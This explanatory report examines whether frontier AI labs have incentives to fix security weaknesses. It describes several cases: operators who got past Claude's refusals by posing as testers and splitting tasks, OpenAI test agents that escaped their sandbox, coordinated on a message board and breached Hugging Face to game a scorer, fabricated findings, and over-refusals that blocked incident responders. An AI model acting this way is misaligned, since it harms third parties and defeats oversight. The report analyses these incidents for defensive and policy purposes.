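# Do Frontier AI Labs Have Reason to Fix Security Weaknesses, and Will Their Customers Wait?

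## What a security fix is at an AI lab, and who is harmed without one

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Labs sell subscriptions to chat and coding assistants. They also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive answers. A business customer may use the model for its own work or build a product on it. Many customers now run agents, which are models connected to tools that let them read files, browse the web, run code and carry out a series of actions on their own.

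A model that writes software well can also find flaws in it, which defenders can repair and attackers can exploit. Security specialists call such abilities dual use. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the level of cyber capability it labels Critical. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

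Most of the people such a model could hurt are outside both the lab and its customer base. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts small and medium-sized businesses, volunteer-run software projects, and local water and electricity utilities among the weakest points in American cyber defence. Losses to outsiders are third-party harms, which economists call externalities.

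At an AI lab, a security fix is a change that closes or reduces a known weakness in the lab's safeguards, its products or the containment of its own agents. A patch to ordinary software can remove a particular bug for good, but jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, are harder to eliminate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, probably exist for any model of this kind. OpenAI says it aims to make finding one take an attacker considerable time and effort. Fixes of this sort make misuse harder but not impossible, so the lab has to keep making them.

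### The layers of safeguard

The innermost layer is training. Developers show the model examples of good answers and of requests it should decline, then reward the responses that human or AI graders prefer. The trained model declines to develop ransomware but still helps a student with a question about network security. This training changes the model's behaviour but leaves its underlying ability in place. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the large labs' industry body, treats that as the main limit of such training, since further training or a jailbreak can undo the refusals. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary, which the company switches on for accounts it rates as higher risk. The model then declines most dual-use requests too.

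Labs also use filters, which they call classifiers, to check requests and answers automatically. OpenAI runs them in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on cybersecurity or biology, then a slower model sorts the answer into a risk category and blocks it if it is dangerous. For some higher-risk uses, another check monitors activity inside the model as it writes. If this check finds a suspicious pattern, it pauses the answer until a further check clears or blocks it. Anthropic makes the block less disruptive on some models by moving the conversation to a less capable model, where it stays until the user switches back.

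A filter can miss a harmful project whose steps each look permissible, so labs also monitor accounts over time. When an account looks suspicious, OpenAI may watch it more closely, apply stricter filters to it, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. A customer that serves many users through the API can attach an identifier to each one, which lets OpenAI act against a single abuser without cutting off the whole product. Still, OpenAI describes account enforcement as coarse. Human review is slow, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that it is hard to define abusive patterns without invading privacy or flagging harmless research.

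The outermost layer is an identity check. Under a trusted access scheme, the lab gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model for defensive work. OpenAI opened its scheme in February 2026 and later added further tiers and a version of its model tuned for security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, has three tiers. Applicants describe their work, prove who they are and attest to their own security controls, and Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Individuals can qualify only for the lowest tier. Anthropic and the US government together review each new organisation for the highest tier. Labs still monitor users after approving them. This layer also has gaps, because people can forge credentials or change employers, and a legitimate organisation may have a dishonest employee.

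Filters, account monitoring and identity checks all depend on someone controlling access to the model. Nobody controls access to an open-weight model once its developer publishes it, because anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. CSIS points out that such models either lack constraints or have ones that users can easily remove. Attackers can therefore turn to open-weight models even after a lab hardens its own product.

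### Three failures, three sets of victims

Accounts of AI security often run together three failures that have little in common except the technology.

The most familiar case is cyber misuse, in which an outsider uses the model to attack systems they have no right to enter. The owner of those systems bears the loss, usually has no contract with the lab, and may never learn which model the attacker used. The lab is best placed to fix the weakness because it controls the model's training, filters and account rules. Its paying customers rarely notice the misuse, but they do notice when a tighter filter blocks their own work. The lab may therefore get more complaints from customers if it fixes the weakness than if it leaves it alone.

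Prompt injection, by contrast, first harms the customer who deployed the agent. An agent has to read material that its owner did not write, such as web pages and other people's documents, and hostile instructions hidden in that material can redirect it. CSIS describes injected prompts that make an AI-based defence system reveal proprietary information or even act against its owner. Because the damage happens in the customer's own files and accounts, the customer has a direct reason to care, even if they discover it late. Strangers can also be harmed when the agent holds their data.

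The lab can train the model to resist hijacking, as OpenAI does by using an automated attacker against its own models. The customer can limit what an agent may read, send or delete. OpenAI also offers business customers alerts when its monitoring detects that an agent may be acting outside its instructions, which could help a security team catch a hijacked agent early. This is the failure that ordinary commercial pressure has the best chance of fixing, because it harms the buyer.

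The remaining failure can happen without an outside attacker. Labs test their models on hacking tasks in closed environments, sometimes with safeguards switched off, and the agents can get out. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached a customer of the computing company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service. None of these victims had a say in how OpenAI ran its test.

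Only the lab can isolate its test networks, monitor the agents inside them and make sure that staff stop a run in time. Its customers see none of this unless the lab discloses an incident or postpones a product. Better filters on the commercial service do not make tests safer if the lab turns the filters off to run them. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented the July breach, but they were turned off as part of the test procedure. The company bases that belief on its own retrospective tests. Even if it is right, the belief concerns the product that customers buy, and the breach came from a test.

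These failures can overlap. An agent can also overstep its instructions while working for a customer, with no hostile text involved. OpenAI treats misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model as separate pathways to harm, and plans for unauthorised action both within the company and when customers use the model. For Astra, it has added a monitor that checks the agent's written reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent may take a harmful action before the monitor stops it.

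### Why a defender looks like an attacker

*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) uses the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code." A programmer might send it before repairing a product, or a thief might send it with somebody else's code, and a good answer is the same for both.

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of where it draws the line. For Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model that it also offers to vetted users with fewer restrictions, it sorts cyber requests into four classes:

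- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or the sabotage of power and water systems. Anthropic blocks these for the model's users even though defenders regularly need a few of the techniques on the list.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, in which a specialist tries to break into a system with its owner's permission.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other available tools can already find.
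- Benign work, such as writing secure code, installing patches or analysing logs.

The trouble lies mainly in the high-risk class, which covers work that security professionals do every day. This work is high-risk because the professional imitates an intruder. Anthropic distinguishes the two by who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A filter has only the text of the conversation and cannot reliably check a claim of permission made in it. Anthropic therefore expected to block the whole class on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it could trust.

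The line also depends on what other labs sell. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and to permit the rest. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks applies the same test. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021, would have been rated serious when no other tool could find the flaw, but would be rated zero today. This is a sensible way to measure added harm, since an attacker gains little from a second source. But it also makes a weakness at one lab look less urgent once a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

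A filter can block harmless requests or let harmful ones through, and a lab must choose which mistake it prefers. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are likely to be harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Security workers soon ran into the blocks. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post, and the security veteran Matt Suiche reported that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. These are individual complaints and don't show how often such blocks occur. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's own figure of under 5% of sessions. That average covers all kinds of work, so the rate for security teams is probably higher.

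OpenAI's figures for Astra give a better idea of how much defenders lose under the standard safeguards. One test covers proof-of-concept exploits, small demonstrations that a flaw is real, which defenders use to decide what to repair first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access level for vetted defenders. For red-teaming, or authorised mock attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. These are the company's own tests, but the gaps are wide enough to conclude that a defender without approval can hardly use the model for this kind of work.

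### What a fix costs, and who pays

Customers complain about false refusals, but safeguards have other drawbacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that monitoring all of Astra's tool use outside the company comes at "significant compute cost", without giving a number. OpenAI does estimate that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks took about 200,000 hours on the equivalent of an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 23 years on a single chip. The estimate excludes the computing that the attacking models used. Filters can also slow down answers, and they need long tuning. Anthropic describes adjusting its biology filters repeatedly to avoid both wrongful blocks and misses. Delay may be the most serious drawback in a race between labs. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections.

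Some of the burden falls directly on customers. Monitoring requires records, and Forrester notes that Anthropic made 30 days of data retention mandatory for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is awkward for a company with confidential data. Vetting takes time and paperwork, and small firms, which are among those that most need help with their defences, may lack the staff to meet the requirements.

Safeguards against misuse take up the lab's computing power and time, and they subject its customers to refused requests and reduced privacy. Most of the benefit goes to outsiders, who bear none of these burdens and have no say in the decision. A fix for prompt injection benefits the people who buy the product. Better containment of test agents mainly protects outsiders and burdens the lab, although a public breach can hurt the lab too. One incentive is unlikely to work equally well for all three. What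 pushes a lab to make each fix? And what can a business customer do in the meantime if it judges the safeguards too weak, or so strict that its own security team cannot work?

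## The Hugging Face breach and two other cases

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. It traced the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence worked for the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group aimed the agent at roughly thirty organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

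Human operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per intrusion. The operators got past Claude's trained refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms running defensive tests, and by splitting the campaign into small tasks that each looked innocent. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

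Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified the authorities and affected organisations. It also improved its filters for cyber misuse and began work on earlier detection. It published a summary on 13 November, about two months after the first signs of the campaign. The company gives no start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the attackers were active before anyone noticed. Anthropic says only that the pretence worked for long enough to let them launch the campaign.

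By Anthropic's account, the company acted without needing a customer to complain. The losses fell on the organisations that the group broke into, whether or not they bought anything from Anthropic. Anthropic's response therefore counts against the simplest prediction, that a lab will ignore harm to third parties. But a company that markets itself on safety has something to gain from showing that it catches spies, and Anthropic used the report to argue that defenders need Claude too. Only Anthropic holds the usage logs, so the public hears about a campaign like this only if the lab detects it and decides to publish.

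### How OpenAI's agents got out

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is much better documented, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside investigators all published accounts. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off its commercial filters to measure the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to have access to the open internet. They could install software only through an internal package store.

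In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the problem to May, when agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in the package store. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic put the store out of service, and this time responders found that agents had gained administrator control. They took the store offline the same day and tightened its rules. OpenAI resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

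OpenAI's staff let the run continue after an alert about odd traffic, but they acted within a day when a service their own researchers needed stopped working. The second alert also came with clearer evidence of a break-in, so the outage may not explain why they acted. Still, OpenAI restarted the tests before the leaders responsible for incident response understood that the agents were communicating with one another. A longer halt would have delayed OpenAI's research, while continuing put other companies at risk without their knowledge.

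The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported more than 17,000 logged events. The company's later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, gives a figure of about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days.

To find out why the agents did this, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and looked for a way to cheat.

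Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had first explained the attack as a search for the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a method for producing the correct answers, but they held back because they expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify any answer obtained the wrong way. On this account, hundreds of agents attacked another company to get around a check that, as far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never built.

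The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They had to rely on AI agents, which they call unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they flag in the text. Checking OpenAI's own report was outside their remit, so the account of the early alerts rests largely on OpenAI's word. The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They admit that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their findings.

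### How the breach came to light

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to pick out worrying signals from routine ones. It reported the attack to law enforcement and published its disclosure on 16 July, when it still did not know whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

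On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own systems. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its public statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert was internal, but it came six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI might still have connected the agents to the break-in without that disclosure, since the credentials were in the files.

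The damage was less than one might expect from the number of actions. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology firm noze of Hugging Face's longer report, lists confirmed access to five datasets with solutions to cyber tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software. OpenAI says its agents also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists.

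Hugging Face, the victim, was also quicker to publish a detailed account. In late July, Forlini (2026) contrasted its 23-page report with OpenAI's short update in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published its full report in August, and it is detailed, including about the alerts that its staff misjudged. A lab has obvious reasons to take its time over such a report, while Hugging Face had users who needed to know whether to change their passwords.

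### The blocked logs

Hugging Face wanted a language model to read the attack log because people would have needed days to work through that many events. Staff first sent the material to frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

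The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours. Because the model ran locally, neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in the log left the company, which is a good reason to choose a local model even when hosted models can do the task.

Hugging Face first named the models that had refused in its longer report. According to noze, they were Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's safeguards hindered the response to an emergency that another lab's agents had caused. Anthropic's own investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the GTG-1002 data the year before, so its models could evidently help with this kind of work, but Hugging Face lacked permission to use them for it.

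Some accounts overstate GLM-5.2's role. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, writes that the company used the model to detect the attack. Hugging Face says its existing monitoring system detected the attack and that it used GLM-5.2 for the analysis afterwards. The refusals made the emergency harder to understand, but the company still had defenses, and its disclosure does not claim that the refusals let the intrusion spread.

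### The argument over guardrails

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, wrote on X that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security." He argued that America only makes itself less competitive by limiting its models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that he also cited Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, which had supposedly fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. That number comes from one developer's account of his own project.

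Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepts in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026) that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts. Beyond that, he would rather hold users responsible for what they do with the tool, as people do with a hammer, than try to make the tool safe. He also accuses labs of stirring up fear to win rules that would hold back their open-weight competitors.

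The hammer comparison works poorly for a hosted model. Anthropic could spot GTG-1002's accounts, ban them and warn the victims because the group used a hosted model, even though open-weight models were available. If the group had run a model on its own machines, no lab could have noticed. Sacks and Ng are right that the safeguards blocked a legitimate defender at a bad moment, but that is a much stronger reason for labs to improve how they recognise defenders than to stop checking who is asking.

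Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that a company under attack cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that get its account flagged. His business depends on open models, and he has long opposed restrictions on them. The company was milder in its official post, where it described the episode as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready.

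The independent developer Simon Willison thinks the restrictions may be making people less safe. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) complains that Fable 5 would not even proofread his article about the breach. He puts much of the blame on the US government. Forlini reports that in June the administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after hearing of a jailbreak in Fable's cyber safeguards. Anthropic was blocked from distributing models in June because its safeguards seemed too weak, then criticized in July because its models were too strict. Losing the right to distribute a model is far worse than a week of bad publicity, so a lab that has just been through this has a strong reason to refuse too much.

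In response, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access scheme and encouraged other defenders to apply. Anthropic said it was adjusting its rate of false refusals, according to SiliconANGLE. Vetted access seems sensible, but it mainly helps with future incidents. OpenAI's scheme had been open since February, and Hugging Face joined only after the attack. Anthropic currently aims to answer applications within seven business days, which is longer than the whole intrusion lasted.

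That leaves the local model as a fallback, and practitioners like the idea. DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*, recommends having one ready for investigations while still using commercial tools where they work better. She teaches a course on local models, so she isn't neutral either. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a ban on Chinese models would have removed this fallback. Hugging Face might then have found another adequate open-weight model, but it would have had to look for one during an emergency.

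Hugging Face's experience may not apply to other companies. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, and running it takes powerful hardware and skilled staff. Hugging Face's business is hosting models, so it was probably among the companies best placed to switch models in the middle of an incident. A water utility could meet the same refusals and be unable to run another model instead.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

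A frontier lab's project helped find two dangerous flaws in PHP before criminals were known to have them. PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. The flaws could let a stranger take over a web server without logging in, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that researchers at two security firms, Calif and Wiz, had found the flaws in August with help from an OpenAI project called Patch the Planet.

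Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes flaws that had been in the code for decades. Wiz's researchers say that proving them exploitable took a chain of steps at the edge of human ability, and that frontier models made it much easier. Wiz belongs to Google Cloud, which stands to benefit from impressive stories about AI. But if the researchers are right, attackers with similar models could have found the same chain.

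The defenders had about two months' head start and nearly lost it at the end. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives a timeline based on the PHP Foundation's review. On 20 October the flaws' identification numbers leaked onto forums, and PHP brought its release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack working. On the morning of the release, the software supplier Chainguard published packages containing the fix more than six hours early.

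Someone may have known about the flaws even sooner. On Amazon's security blog, Moses reports that an attacker tried to exploit them on 17 October, four days before disclosure and the official patch. The target was a decoy system that Amazon runs to observe attackers. Amazon does not know how the attacker got the information, and ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* adds that the company could not tell whether the early attempts would have worked on real servers. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* describes exploitation as having begun before disclosure, which is true of attempts, but nobody has shown that a break-in happened that early.

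After the patch came out, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw attempted attacks rise from thousands to millions. Few seem to have succeeded in the first days. Sophos, a security company, withdrew its report of a successful breach after a closer look. A researcher at Pluto Security told TechRadar that much of the public attack code did not work reliably on real systems, and that a good deal of it had been written with AI and checked very little. He expected the code to improve. The security firm VulnCheck had already built an attack that worked against several versions of PHP.

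French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took sites offline until they could install the PHP patches. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider doing the same with any system they could not fix at once. Going offline was tolerable because PHP had announced what time it would release the patches. A business that thinks a lab's safeguards are too weak has no such date to wait for, because no single patch will end jailbreaks for good.

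Many other servers will stay vulnerable because, as the forensics specialist Hal Pomeranz told Help Net Security, numerous embedded and forgotten installations will never get the update. PHP's developers have done their part by publishing a fix, and they lose little when an attacker breaks into an abandoned server. The server's owner and the people whose data is on it bear the loss.

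## Economic models of who pays for safeguards

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. The answer depends on the firm's expected loss, which is the cost of a breach multiplied by its probability. Spending on security reduces this loss, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before.

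In the simplest version of the model, a firm that spends z cuts its expected loss to E/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. The firm wants the lowest total of loss and spending, so it keeps spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar. That happens when αE/(αz + 1)² = 1, which gives an ideal budget of

z* = (√(αE) − 1)/α.

If αE is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, and the firm spends nothing.

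In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm bears the whole loss. When criminals misuse an AI model, most of the loss falls on strangers, so the lab's E includes only the part it bears through lawsuits, lost business or trouble with the government. The table shows how much difference this makes, using invented figures in millions of dollars, with a total expected loss of 100 and an α of 0.1.

| Share of the loss that the firm bears | Its ideal budget | Expected loss that remains, for everyone | Loss plus spending |
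|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.6 | 31.6 | 53 |
| Half | 12.4 | 44.7 | 57 |
| A fifth | 4.1 | 70.7 | 75 |
| A tenth | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Even the firm that bears the whole loss leaves $31.6 million of expected harm in place, because removing more would cost more than it saves. A breach therefore doesn't prove that a lab spent too little. The firm in the last row stands to lose $10 million but has no financial reason to spend anything on safeguards.

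With this formula, the ideal budget never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb prove a ceiling of about 37% for the two broad families of formulas they study. In one of those families, protection becomes very expensive when an attack is almost certain to succeed, so the firm does best to protect moderately vulnerable information and spend nothing on the most vulnerable. In their example, with $400,000 at stake, spending is worthwhile only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%.

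A lab that thought its filters were nearly useless against skilled attackers could use the same reasoning to give up on them. OpenAI aims to make jailbreaks slow to find, which makes economic sense only if more spending still delays attackers by a useful amount.

The model also assumes a fixed threat, whereas real attackers adapt. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who responds to the defender, and finds that the defender's best budget is then generally well above Gordon and Loeb's figure. That budget can also jump as the system's initial vulnerability changes, so a small change in a lab's estimate of its own weakness could justify a large change in spending.

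If one lab tightens its filters, criminals may also move to a rival's model, in which case the first lab avoids the scandal but the public gains little. A lab may then spend more on safeguards than the harm they prevent would justify, because part of its benefit comes from shifting the scandal to a rival. This counteracts the shortfall in the table, though probably only for attackers who can switch to an equally good model.

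### A lab that sells to competing businesses

In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI systems, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers a way to work out when it would.

The model has one provider, which could be a frontier lab, and several businesses that buy access to its AI model and compete with one another. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot makes the agencies more efficient, but it may give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage an agency's reputation. The game runs in four steps:

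1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each business bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each business decides how much further safety training to do for its own use.
4. The businesses decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to the total. Economists call this Cournot competition.

Each business has a cost per sale of a + b/n^β. The first term, a, is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The second term is the cost of accidents that better training would prevent, where b sets the size of that cost, n is the amount of safety training data, and β sets how quickly more data reduces the cost. This term has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas. The provider's data count for less than a business's own because they are less specific to that business's work.

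A business that reduces its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking sales from its competitors. The competitors have the same reason to invest in safety, and much of each one's gain is the others' loss. Together they spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, just as rival shops may spend more on advertising than suits them as a group.

The size of the effect depends on how many businesses there are and how alike their products are. Suppose there are five businesses, β is 1, and similarity is 0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. By Tsoy's formulas, each business then aims for a safety level about 1.5 times the one that would maximise industry profit, but about 3% below the one that is best for businesses and consumers together. If similarity rises to 0.8, each business aims about 9% above the level that is best for both groups.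 But competition also shrinks profits, and in some ranges of the model tougher competition lowers the total amount of safety training.

In the main economic model, the provider bears no accident costs and earns a return on safety only because business customers will pay a higher fee for a safer AI model. But it has to do the training before it bargains over the fee, and it then receives only part of the value it has created. Its customers might all gain by paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for a benefit that its competitors will share.

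The provider does only a quarter of the training that would maximise joint profit if it has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription, and produces data whose usefulness to customers grows with the square root of the amount. This holds as long as the customers also do some training of their own. The provider does even less if it charges per token, the unit in which labs usually meter use of their models, because such fees make each sale more expensive and customers use the model less.

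In this range the final products are no less safe, because the customers make up whatever the provider leaves out. But they pay more for that safety, since five businesses each do work that the provider could have done once. This is somewhat reassuring about chatbots that offer bad advice, but not about a jailbroken model in the hands of a criminal, because extra training by a travel agency doesn't change what the criminal's copy of the service does.

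### What the model leaves out

Two of Tsoy's assumptions limit what the model can show about cyberattacks. First, Tsoy assumes that accidents harm customers, through fines or damage to their reputations. When an attacker uses a lab's model to break into a hospital, the lab's ordinary business customers lose nothing, so they will not pay a higher fee to prevent it. In the formula, their b is close to zero. Second, Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that training data can steadily reduce.

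Tsoy's framework also assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful, because the business has already chosen its preferred balance between safety and usefulness, and more data only helps it hit that balance more accurately. But cyber safeguards often make a model less useful, as Hugging Face found when filters blocked its attack logs. If a lab fixes a weakness with a stricter filter, the product may be worth less to a customer with a security team, and the lab may have to charge less for it.

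In an extension of the model, a customer that can switch to a rival lab can negotiate a lower fee, but the first provider's best level of safety training stays the same. This holds only if switching is costly for customers. If it were free, the providers would compete their profits away. An open-weight alternative also strengthens the customer's bargaining position. A customer that takes the open-weight model generally ends up with less total safety training, because it has only its own.

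### Moving the bill, and adding to it

Tsoy also considers a provider that is legally liable for accidents. If a regulator only splits the existing liability between provider and customers, the provider raises its fee to cover its new costs, the customers pay less in damages, and everyone invests as before. Whether the lab or the business using its model pays for an accident may therefore matter less than it seems to, at least where the two can bargain freely.

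New liability is different because it adds costs that neither side bore before. It encourages investment by making accidents more expensive, but it also makes the business less profitable, so the companies sell less and have less to gain from safety. The first effect is larger if training can prevent most of the accidents. For example, if new liability doubles the preventable part of the cost and reduces the profit margin by 5%, the businesses' target level of safety rises by about 38% with β at 1. If most accidents would happen however well anyone trained the model, the second effect could be larger, and investment would fall.

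Liability brings in new costs for a lab and its customers when a cyberattack harms a third party, such as a hospital. The hospital usually bears those costs now, and a rule that shifted them to the lab would give the lab and its customers something to bargain about. The result also suggests that liability has a limit, because a lab can prevent only some misuse, and charging it for the rest mostly raises prices.

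In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the finished product raises investment unless businesses already exceed it, in which case it has no effect. Requiring the provider to do more safety training never lowers total investment, and a moderate requirement raises industry profit when customers are also doing safety work, because the provider would otherwise invest too little. An overly strict rule can make customers give up the AI model or can drive the provider out of the market. Fines work much like new liability, while subsidies raise both investment and profits at the public's expense.

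*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak rule can leave safety lower than no rule at all. One possible reason is that a provider does less once it knows the law will make its customer meet the minimum anyway. Tsoy doesn't find this effect and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which has a single customer, a simple quadratic cost for safety and no explicit bargaining or competition.

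A rule aimed only at the businesses that deploy AI could fail if labs respond by doing less to make their models safe. In Tsoy's model, a rule for the labs raises safety as long as they stay in the market. But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that measure safety correctly and fines large enough to make labs comply. A regulator that tests a model's filters will miss some jailbreaks, and a lab could train its model to pass the test.

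### When the damage is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages that a court could award. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who applies this idea to AI labs. If an attacker used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage and Anthropic were worth $800 billion, the company would be insolvent long before it had paid in full. Ball concludes that firms have "little incentive" to avoid such disasters if prevention costs them money now.

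A fix that lowers the chance of this attack by 0.1 percentage points would save society an expected $5 billion, which is 0.1% of $5 trillion. It would save the company at most $0.8 billion, because the company cannot lose more than it is worth. If the fix costs $2 billion, society would gain a net $3 billion, but the company would lose at least $1.2 billion by paying for it.

The cap also affects which fixes a company prefers. Faster detection might stop such an attack halfway and reduce the damage from $5 trillion to $2.5 trillion. The public would benefit enormously, but the company would go bankrupt either way. The company has a financial reason to make a ruinous attack less likely, but no financial reason to limit the damage from one unless it can reduce it to an amount the company could survive.

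Ball does not oppose liability in general, and in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* he grants that people who want liability to push labs towards safety "have a point". Baker accepts his reasoning about the cap but thinks "little incentive" is too strong, because the prospect of losing the whole company is still a large incentive. Baker uses a lower cap of $400 billion because much of a company's market value would vanish before the company paid anything. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, avoiding it is worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company.

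Baker then assumes that each dollar of safety spending prevents less damage than the one before. In this version, the company voluntarily spends $13.3 million, while the ideal amount for society is $35.2 million. The company bears only 8% of the expected loss but spends 38% of the ideal amount because the first dollars prevent the most damage. About $109 million of expected damage remains after this spending. Baker puts the figure at $122 million, which appears to include the money spent.

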